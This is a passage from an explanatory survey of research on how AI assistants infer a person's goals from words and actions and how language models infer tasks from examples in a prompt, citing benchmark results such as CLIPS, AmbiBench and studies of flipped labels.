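Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the grid game. They compared it with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions, with a literal assistant that carried out the instruction as efficiently as possible, and with GPT-4V, a 2023 model that can interpret images. They also asked 100 people to judge the person's goal and how the assistant should help. Each participant judged 15 problems.

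| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help | Plan length (CLIPS = 1) | Correlation with people's choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.45 |
| Literal assistant | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.11 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

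Precision is the share of the selected keys and doors that were correct. Guessing among the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, and actions alone did barely better. Adding actions to an instruction helped much more, raising the probability from 0.55 to 0.74. No method could reach 1, because some problems left several goals possible even after all the evidence.

The probabilities CLIPS assigned to possible goals also correlated at 0.93 with the average of people's ratings, compared with 0.85 for a typical participant's ratings.

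In 25 simulated household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 using the person's words and actions together, compared with 0.37 using words alone and 0.25 using actions alone. In one problem, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", so the assistant has to infer from the plates that they want three of each.

The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence of what a language model could do with better input, because GPT-4V saw only a final image of each problem and had no worked examples, while CLIPS had an exact formal description of the grid, its rules and the possible goals. The helpfulness measures also favour CLIPS somewhat, because they come from a simulated person who followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes. The human ratings are better evidence that CLIPS's inferences are reasonable, since the raters were not programmed to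 assume a joint plan.

### What newer models can do

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, adapted 16 of the CLIPS grids into 20 problems and gave them to language models without a separate planner. With two worked problems in the prompt, GPT-4o inferred the person's goal 50% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 60% and Gemma-3-27B 5%. Seven worked answers and some extra rules raised these figures to 85%, 80% and 30%. The 52 people who tried the problems after seeing the two worked ones averaged 80%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 matched people only when given more guidance than people had, and the difference between 85% and 80% is a single problem.

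A good observer should also become more accurate as it sees more of the person's actions. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this in four formal planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each prompt listed the candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. The researchers compared the models with a conventional program that identifies landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a given goal must include. The program chooses the goal for which it has seen the largest share of landmarks.

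| Method | 10% of actions | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o did barely better with ten times as much evidence, which suggests that it relied on its prior expectations about the goals. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, did nearly as well as the landmark program when it saw the whole plan. Its lead when it saw only 10% of the plan is less impressive than it looks, because an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, and GPT-OSS-20B named almost five goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the program.

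This test may understate the ability of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. It wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, compared with roughly 7,000 to 11,000 for GPT-OSS-20B, so it probably reasoned much less. The prompt also didn't mention that the list of actions could have gaps, and some models judged the incomplete sequences impossible. Still, Gusmão and colleagues found that all the models were overconfident when they had little evidence. In one problem, GPT-5.4 narrowed the options to four goals, including the right one, and then committed to just one.

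An assistant that helps while the person is still working also loses time whenever it changes its guess about the goal. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as helpers in a grid game where a simulated person was bringing two blocks together. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had to respond without extended reasoning, didn't speed up the task. Their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and failed to pick up a block before the task ended. In a simulated household, they sped up the person's work by 9.4% and 17.7%, respectively.

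Assistants on phones and computers have to work out both what a person wants and when to offer help. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang et al., 2026) tested models that watched a simulated user of phone apps and proposed tasks without being asked. For example, if the user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate messages that they are out of soap, the assistant might offer to add soap to the list. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 42% of runs. The simulated user accepted 78% of Claude's proposals, but Claude succeeded in all four attempts on only 18% of tasks.

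Some proposals came too early. In 15–23% of cases with the four larger models, the user first looked for more information instead of accepting or rejecting the proposal. For example, an assistant might read a whole email and offer to schedule a meeting when the user has seen only the start of it in a notification. The assistant may have correctly predicted what the user will want, but the user hasn't read enough to know that yet.

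*PIRA-Bench* (2026) reports a different error in tests where models watched a user's screen. Frontier models identified many of the user's intentions, but when the recordings included irrelevant material, they also inferred intentions the user didn't have.

### Assistance games

CLIPS is an approximate solution to an assistance game, a formal model of this kind of cooperation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which a human and a robot act in turn, and both try to bring about what the human wants. The robot begins with only a prior over possible objectives, while the human knows both the objective and this prior. In the paper's running example, they build a shape out of blocks, and only the human knows which shape.

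Because the robot is watching, the human may choose an action partly to reveal the goal. The robot should then interpret that action in light of the human's whole strategy, including what the human would have done with a different objective. Finding the best pair of strategies for the human and the robot is intractable in general. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a model of how the human plans and speaks, so they only have to solve for the robot's strategy.

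### Goals and irrationality

That model of the human can't come from observation alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

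Preferring simple explanations would not rule out such strange planners. Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards. The two descriptions are about equally simple, because converting one into the other takes only two minus signs. Other absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, are probably simpler than the true one. This part of the argument is less formal than the first, because the simplicity of a description depends on the language it is written in.

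In the example with two goals, a negative β describes a person who prefers less efficient actions. With β = −1, a step left gives A a probability of 0.12, instead of 0.88 with β = 1. An observer who considers the two values of β equally likely will keep the probability of A at 0.5, no matter how many steps left they see.

Inverse planning avoids this problem by assuming that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observers need such assumptions, but argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. An assistant could adopt them too. CLIPS closely matches its human raters, which suggests that its assumptions are similar to theirs, at least in a simple game.

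Assuming that people are roughly rational is fairly safe when they are fetching keys, but riskier when they make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who keeps postponing a dental appointment may not want to go, or may want to but procrastinate. The Boltzmann policy treats mistakes as random, so each further delay makes it look more likely that they don't want to go. An observer can add procrastination to the model, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that infers specific biases and preferences together, but someone still has to decide which biases to include. Asking the person also requires an assumption, because speech is behaviour too, and an answer helps only if the listener assumes that the speaker means it.

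### Goals that are not on the list

CLIPS chose among four gems in the grid game and 6–12 goals in the household problems, so it could not infer a goal outside those options.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GOOD, which uses a language model to propose goals in ordinary language during a conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) explains that GOOD has a language model simulate a user with each goal, then uses the resulting likelihoods to update the probability of each. GOOD adds and removes goals as the conversation continues. However, it infers goals only from dialogue and ignores the user's actions.

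Other methods propose goals that could explain a person's actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to generate hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a robot's possible tasks as Python programs, which can express the order of steps and where things should go. Generating proposals covers far more tasks than a fixed list, but the right one may not be among them.

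When goals are open-ended, some can also be so broad that they fit almost anything a person does. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a household goal that involves every available object. To avoid inferring such goals, they had a language model rate how plausible each goal was, apart from the person's actions. Without these ratings, the speedup from their helper fell from 19.1% to 17.0%.

A system can also help without inferring a goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes systems that adjust a person's commands to a robot so that its movements look more like an expert's. These systems don't need a list of goals, but they can't plan a sequence of subtasks and may struggle with tasks unlike those in their training data. The paper itself uses a particle filter, which tracks a limited set of weighted hypotheses instead of every possibility.

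### The cost of planning

Inverse planning requires a plan for every candidate goal, and CLIPS also has to update these plans as the situation changes. In the grid game, each search could examine up to about 262,000 states. In the household problems, searching was too slow or too unreliable, so Tan and colleagues worked out a formula by hand to estimate the remaining cost.

The landmark program that Gusmão and colleagues used avoids most of this work. It identifies the actions each goal requires once, then only counts how many of them appear in the observations. It took less than five seconds per problem on average, but it needs a formal description of the domain and a list of goals.

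Training can also move the computation to an earlier stage. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports training an assistant for a building game in Minecraft with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to list. The assistant completed about 27% of the goal itself when it worked with a simulated person on structures it had not seen in training.

Zhang and colleagues' method, MindZero, trains a small language model to infer goals directly. Given a series of actions, the model proposes several goals and assigns each a probability. It receives a higher reward when these goals make the observed actions likely, as estimated by a planner or another language model, so nobody has to label the true goals. It also receives a bonus for spreading its probability over several goals. After training, it can infer goals without running a planner for each one.

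In the grid game where GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't help, models trained this way sped up the task by 23.0% and 24.5%. Proposing several possible goals was important. In the household simulation, the full method gave a speedup of 19.1%, compared with 10.3% when the model proposed only one goal and 5.2% without the bonus. In a test with 12 people, the trained model sped up the task by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% before training and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, though the difference from Gemini was not statistically significant.

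This makes inference faster, but it still relies on assumptions about how people act. The reward depends on the judge's idea of a sensible action, so if the judge mistakes procrastination for a lack of interest, the trained model will probably learn to make the same mistake.

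## How does a pretrained network pick a task from the examples in its prompt?

MindZero learns to infer goals because its training rewards good inferences. Ordinary language models are pretrained only to predict the next token of existing text, but they can often perform a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

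Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that models learn to infer a task from examples because each document they train on keeps to a hidden concept that shapes what comes next. A short biography, for example, usually gives a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A model that recognises a biography early on can predict the rest more accurately, so pretraining favours models that infer the concept. When such a model reads "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it infers the concept that the examples share and continues with "Polish".

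The prediction is an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = the sum of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt) over all concepts

Xie and colleagues write this as an integral, which also covers a continuous range of concepts. P(concept | prompt) is the posterior, so each concept's prediction is weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt. The network doesn't have to choose a single concept. If the examples consistently fit one concept better than the others, its weight approaches 1 and the others stop affecting the prediction.

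### Odds of one task against another

With only two candidate tasks, odds are easier to work with. Each example multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the example's probability under one task divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose a user wants an agent to sort customer messages by urgency, and labels some examples A (urgent) or B (not urgent) without explaining the labels. The agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the task is to sort by tone rather than urgency. An angry, urgent message labelled A fits both tasks equally well, as does a friendly message labelled B that can wait. A friendly but urgent message labelled A is more informative. If the agent allows for some labelling mistakes and gives that label a probability of 0.8 under urgency and 0.2 under tone, the example favours urgency by a factor of 4.

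| Examples so far | Odds of urgency against tone | Probability of urgency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Ten that fit both tasks | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One informative example added | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| Two added | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| Three added | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |

The ten ambiguous examples don't change the relative probability of the two tasks, and neither would a thousand, so with only such examples the prior alone determines which task is more likely. Experiments on feature biases test which task networks pick in these cases. Two informative examples are enough to make urgency the more likely task, but the other task still affects the prediction. For a new message that is friendly but urgent, the formula gives label A a probability of 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.58.

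A pragmatic listener might learn something even from the ambiguous examples by considering why the user chose them. Xie and colleagues leave this out because they treat examples as random draws from the task.

The first informative example also makes the agent less certain, lowering the probability it assigns to its favoured task from 0.90 to 0.69. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) notes that typical prompts narrow a Bayesian predictor's range of likely tasks and only an atypical prompt can widen it. A user with an unexpected task will tend to write atypical prompts.

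### When the right concept wins

A prompt full of examples doesn't look much like a document. In a biography, "German" is usually followed by an occupation and hardly ever by the start of another example, such as "Mahatma Gandhi". These joins between examples are improbable under every concept, but they may be slightly less improbable under a wrong one, and would then count as evidence for it.

Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still wins if it is distinguishable from every other concept. This requires, for each wrong concept:

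information in one example > possible error from its start + possible error from the delimiter

The delimiter is the marker between examples, such as a line break. The information is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each token in the example. Each divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it measures how strongly a token is evidence against the wrong concept. If an example typically favours the intended task by a factor of 4, and the join between examples can favour the wrong one by at most a factor of 2, each example still at least doubles the odds of the intended task. If a join could favour the wrong task by a factor of 5, the proof would not apply, although the network might still pick the right task.

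Longer examples help because they contain more informative tokens for each unnatural join. Xie and colleagues showed, under some further assumptions, that even when two concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, the extra error shrinks as examples get longer. Concepts that are hard to tell apart lead to similar predictions, so confusing them adds little error. But this holds only because the new input comes from the same source as the examples. If all the urgent messages in the prompt are angry, and friendly urgent ones start arriving next week, confusing urgency with tone will cause many errors.

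The proof relies on strong assumptions. The network must have learned the pretraining distribution exactly, and the intended concept must have occurred in pretraining. Documents must also come from hidden Markov models, simple processes in which each hidden state depends only on the one before. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

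To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created GINC, a set of 1,000 artificial documents with about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Networks trained on it were more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, accuracy was 60% for a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), 85% for a 16-layer transformer, and 96% for an LSTM, an older type of network.

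Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the structure. When all the documents came from a single concept, adding examples to the prompt didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the documents contained every possible transition between tokens at random, so exposure to varied sequences isn't enough. This is good evidence that these small networks learn from a prompt by inferring its concept. But the networks failed on prompts from five new concepts, so they could only choose among concepts from their training.

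### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Large models can do somewhat more than this. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels, then relies on what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from how the examples pair inputs with labels.

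Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. In one condition, they assigned the usual labels at random. A model can't learn the right mapping from random pairs, so any success comes from recognizing the task. In another condition, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed all description of the task, so the model had to learn the mapping from the examples.

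With random labels, even the smallest models did better than chance. Given eight examples, the GPT-3 and OPT models with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 and 5 percentage points respectively. Accuracy improved little with larger models or more examples. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the study did as well with arbitrary labels as with the usual ones.

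The results for random labels fit Xie and colleagues' account, since a film review followed by "positive" or "negative" suggests sentiment analysis even when the label is wrong. The results for arbitrary labels are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the new labels to a concept from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. Sorting messages into A and B by urgency could work this way, because the idea of urgency is already familiar from pretraining.

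When the examples in a prompt contradict what the labels normally mean, a model can follow either the examples or the normal meanings. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) by flipping every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled negative. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should do worse than chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, while small models barely changed their answers.

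Further training on instructions made PaLM, a Google model, less likely to follow flipped labels. Scored against the unflipped labels, the original PaLM's accuracy dropped as low as 31%, which is below chance because it often followed the flipped ones. The instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance, though they were better than the original models at learning unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning therefore improved task learning, but it strengthened the models' reliance on the usual meanings of labels even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones.

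All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and later results suggest that size isn't the only factor. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depended on understanding a given text. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the flipped label for only about 52% of film reviews, which is close to chance. The paper also reports that models never overrode the labels' usual meaning, but its measure could only give zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers flipped. Examples in the prompt taught the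 flipped answers poorly, and fine-tuning worked much better.

Recognition and learning also appear to rely on different parts of a network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies a separate set of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) for each. Removing the recognition heads destroyed the model's ability to recognise the task, while removing the learning heads mainly made its answers less accurate. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more were worse at in-context learning.

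### Testing whether the inference is Bayesian

Bayes' rule describes what a network might compute, but not how. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys several proposed mechanisms. One is the induction head, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what followed it. In another, the network performs something like gradient descent, the usual training method, while it processes the prompt. The survey also covers evidence against this second proposal, including differences in how gradient descent and in-context learning respond to the order of the examples.

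These mechanisms may be compatible with the Bayesian account. In one study that Zhou and colleagues describe, small transformers learned a statistical version of the induction head, which brought their predictions close to those of an ideal Bayesian predictor.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, challenged the Bayesian account. Their test applies when the order of the data doesn't matter, as with repeated flips of one coin. Suppose a Bayesian predictor sees 50 flips and gives heads a probability of 0.3. It then generates 25 more flips itself and predicts again. The new prediction may be higher or lower in any one run, but the average over many runs must still be 0.3, because flips it made up contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

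Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4, though they ran only some of the tests on GPT-4. When generating 25 coin flips, most models kept the property, but GPT-4 violated it for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent with 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

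Some of these failures could come from small errors that accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of runs with 25 steps and 63% of runs with 100. Falck and colleagues kept the sequences fairly short and removed outliers because of this problem.

They also checked whether the models became more certain about a coin with more flips. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian predictor's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips.

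These results show that the older models were not ideal Bayesian predictors for data whose order is irrelevant. They are weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' account, in which the network learns from documents, where order usually matters. Even an exact Bayesian predictor for such documents could treat the order of examples in a prompt as meaningful. In the GINC experiments, rearranging the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10–40%. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for users, who don't expect the order of their examples to change the task.

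Using their invented proteins, Filbry and colleagues found that newer models also depart from Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. They also asked models for the probabilities of related events. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers contradicted one another in more than half the cases for almost every model and rule tested. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 open-weight model. With reasoning enabled, Gemma's beliefs also stayed mostly consistent over ten questions in Twenty Questions. But a model that reasons in words can apply Bayes' rule deliberately, so this consistency isn't evidence that its network applies the rule implicitly when it predicts a token.

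### Several tasks at once

If a network averages over tasks, its output probabilities should sometimes reflect more than one of them. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed examples from three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each. In one set of tasks, each input was a country, and the answer was its capital, its continent or its name in capital letters. In all four sets, each model assigned substantial probability to the answers for at least two tasks.

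The mix of outputs didn't exactly match the mix of examples. Llama-3 was given equal numbers of additions with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish. For 91 + 83, it gave the four forms of the answer probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, in descending order. Across prompts, it was biased toward numerals, while Qwen was biased toward English. Within the Qwen family, larger models came closer to the proportions in the prompt.

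Xiong and colleagues also trained a small transformer only on prompts that each contained a single task, such as copying the second of eight characters. When they then gave it a prompt with equal numbers of examples from two tasks, it assigned each task's answer a probability of about 0.5.

This shows that a network can prepare answers to several tasks at once, but it is weaker evidence that its probabilities represent doubt about which task the user intended. Suppose a prompt contains 15 examples of one task and 5 of another, and each example favours its own task by a factor of 4. A Bayesian predictor that assumes there is only one task would favour the first by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The small transformer's probabilities instead roughly followed the proportions in the prompt. That is sensible if the user switches between tasks, but not if the user has one task in mind and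 made a few mistakes.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for task vectors in Llama-3 8B, which are patterns of internal activity that represent a task. When a prompt mixed examples of different tasks, its vector lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, at a position that depended on the proportion of examples from each. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into the model, it gave some probability to both tasks' answers. But it also produced more irrelevant outputs than it did with a mixed prompt, so blending task vectors explains only part of how the model responds to mixed prompts.

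The mixture usually disappears after the first token, when the model tends to continue with a single task because that token is now part of its context. An agent that gave the intended task a probability of 0.64 may therefore produce an answer with no sign of the alternative.

### Memorised tasks or a general rule

The GINC networks failed on new concepts, while large models can learn at least some new mappings. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, developed a theory of when a network fails on new tasks and when it learns them. They trained small transformers on a fixed number of tasks drawn from a much wider range, then compared them with two Bayesian predictors, a memorising one that considers only the training tasks and a generalising one that considers the whole range.

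In one of their three settings, the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. Suppose there were two training urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, and the prompt shows six red balls out of ten. The memorising predictor gives odds of 16 to 1 for the 80% urn and a probability of 0.76 that the next ball is red. The generalising predictor starts with every proportion of red equally likely, so its probability is (6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.58. If the balls come from a new urn with 60% red, the generalising predictor is much closer to the true probability.

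Wurgaft and colleagues found that a network's behaviour is close to a weighted average of the two. The log-odds of the memorising predictor are:

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks. ΔK^β represents the memorising predictor's extra complexity, which comes from having to store every task. The weight on memorising is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η)), so at η = 0 both predictors count equally. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to some of the network's predictions.

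Early in training, the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. As training continues, the memorising predictor's better fit gradually outweighs its complexity, and the network may lose its ability to handle new tasks. Training on a greater variety of tasks delays this change because there is more to memorise. Wider networks memorise more readily, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

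With only three fitted constants per setting, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including for combinations of training time and task variety that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used for fitting. It explained 97% of the variation in linear regression, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions in the urn setting, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92.

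The theory also clarifies the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian. A network that generalises beyond its training tasks looks non-Bayesian to someone who assumes its prior should cover only those tasks, but it is close to optimal for the wider range of tasks. The prior a network uses depends on its training.

So far, the formula applies only to small networks whose training tasks researchers can count. Nobody can list the tasks in a large language model's training text, and the model may use many more than two strategies. Some of its training tasks are common and others very rare, and the two kinds may lead to different behaviour. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies this with small networks trained on three frequent tasks and a pool of rare ones. With a small pool, a network can memorise every task, but a large pool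 forces it to develop a general strategy for the rare ones.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) presents a mathematical model of how examples shift a pretrained language model's beliefs. The mathematical model predicted how likely the language model was to give flipped sentiment labels, based on the number of examples and the amount of steering (direct changes to the language model's internal activity). On data not used for fitting, these predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the language model's behaviour. The language model needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as it would if the flipped task had a much lower prior.

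### Setting the prior from the context

If training fixes the prior, a user with an unusual task has to provide enough examples to overcome it every time. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) describe a network that takes its prior from the context instead. Its prompt begins with several complete datasets from related tasks, followed by a few examples of the current task. A special token distinguishes the two, so the network can use the related datasets to learn which tasks are likely and the examples to identify the current one.

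In the customer-message example, the related datasets might show that this user sorts by urgency about half the time. The odds would then start at 1 to 1, and the two informative examples would raise them to 16 to 1 instead of 16 to 9.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial regression problems, with 20 related datasets of 50 points each. On priors within the range covered in training, its predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian method that knew the correct form of the model, and it was much faster. In one test, a network without the related datasets did worse with only five examples of the current task, but caught up when it had 20 examples. Bayes' rule implies this result, since the prior matters less as evidence accumulates.

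Zhu and colleagues tested whether the network was treating the related datasets as further examples of the present task. They kept that task fixed and changed only the related data. The network's predictions were much closer to those of a method that correctly used the related data as a prior than to those of a method that pooled all the data.

This result doesn't show that a deployed assistant makes the same distinction when its context contains a user's earlier jobs. The network was small, it was trained to use related datasets in this way, and special tokens marked where those datasets were. An assistant usually has to infer whether an earlier job is part of the present request or only evidence of what the user tends to want.

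A prior from context can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to predict air temperatures, with and without related datasets from the same region at other times. When the training data covered all of 2019, adding two related datasets improved predictions for both 2019 and 2020. But when the training data covered only the first half of the year, adding related datasets raised the average squared error on the second half from 0.007 to 1.254. The network had apparently learned to rely on relationships between the datasets that no longer held in the new season.

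## Which reading wins when the examples fit several tasks?

If every example in a prompt fits two tasks equally well, the model's choice between them depends only on its prior. Testing the model on an input for which the two tasks require different answers shows which task it favours by default. Several research teams have designed such prompts to find out what the defaults are and how easily a user can change them.

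### AmbiBench

Every sentence in AmbiBench, the benchmark from Tamkin and colleagues, has two features that could explain its label. In "The hawk is in the canyon", the subject is an animal and the location is outdoors. Other sentences pair a religious or secular leader with "he" or "she", or a proper or common noun with a negated or affirmative verb. The model has to infer which of the two features determines whether to output X or Y.

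In the first experiment, each model saw two labelled sentences, such as "The hawk is in the canyon" (X) and "The director is in the museum" (Y). It then had to label a third, such as "The hiker is in the meadow". The answer is Y if the label depends on the subject, since the hiker and the director are both human, and X if it depends on the location, since the meadow and the canyon are both outdoors. Informative instructions identified the relevant feature, while uninformative ones indicated only that the category was withheld. Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction.

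Without the feature's name, people and many of the models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Some plain language models scored lower because they often answered with other letters. People got every negation prompt right, however, perhaps because a "not" stands out. But without the feature's name, a prompt looks the same whether the intended feature is negation or the proper noun paired with it, so someone who always goes by negation will get every proper-noun prompt wrong. The size of this preference is uncertain because only 84 people took part in this experiment and each answered a single prompt.

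When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. The OpenAI models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were large and trained on human feedback, came close. All the other models did relatively poorly, including plain davinci with 175 billion parameters and the smaller models trained on human feedback.

The second experiment withheld the category but provided up to 20 examples, with the two features varying independently. Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, which guesses until the examples rule out one feature and is always right after that. Each example after the first has a one in two chance of distinguishing the features, so the probability that n examples identify the task is 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. This is 0.88 after four examples and 0.998 after ten.

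All the models fell well short of the oracle, but text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants. People did about as well as curie, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained without human feedback, which beat the much larger davinci. Training on human feedback made curie worse and davinci much better, so neither size nor feedback reliably improved results on its own. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best result superhuman, since people may have become tired or distracted over 20 sentences.

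A model could also use the right feature without being able to name it. The researchers gave 20 examples to text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, then asked what the withheld category was. The models sometimes answered correctly when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with the other features.

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the human feedback data happened to include ambiguous instructions followed by examples, which would have taught the models to rely on the examples. To test this, they fine-tuned plain davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and appeared to beat it over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning davinci on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance.

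This control is good evidence that the ambiguity made the difference. But the new tasks also had exactly two candidate features in short sentences built from templates. Davinci may have learned to check which of two features matches the labels, which would help less when a request could mean many things.

Examples can also fit several tasks by accident. In a mock workplace case, Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two examples of commands that create cloud storage for an employee. Both employees had Japanese names, and both commands placed the storage in Japan. When the next employee had a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes placed the storage elsewhere, and did so far more often for White American names than for Greek or Indian ones. Adding one example with a non-Japanese name made the model almost always keep the storage in Japan for other names of the same origin.

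### Defaults that resist correction

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used real text instead of templates. They gave davinci and text-davinci-002 prompts with 16 examples, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, the reviews labelled 1 might all be positive and end with an exclamation mark, while those labelled 0 might all be negative and end with a full stop. The researchers tested the models on 1,200 items for which the two features predicted different labels.

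In these tests, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment rather than punctuation for 99.1% of reviews, and sentiment rather than length for 98.6%. Davinci had nearly the same preferences. The two models differed on tasks with pairs of texts. When the label could depend on whether one sentence follows from another or on a shallower feature such as shared words, text-davinci-002 used the logical relation 66.1% of the time and davinci 31.9%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. On comments that could be sorted by toxicity or by a feature such as the religion mentioned, neither model had a clear preference overall.

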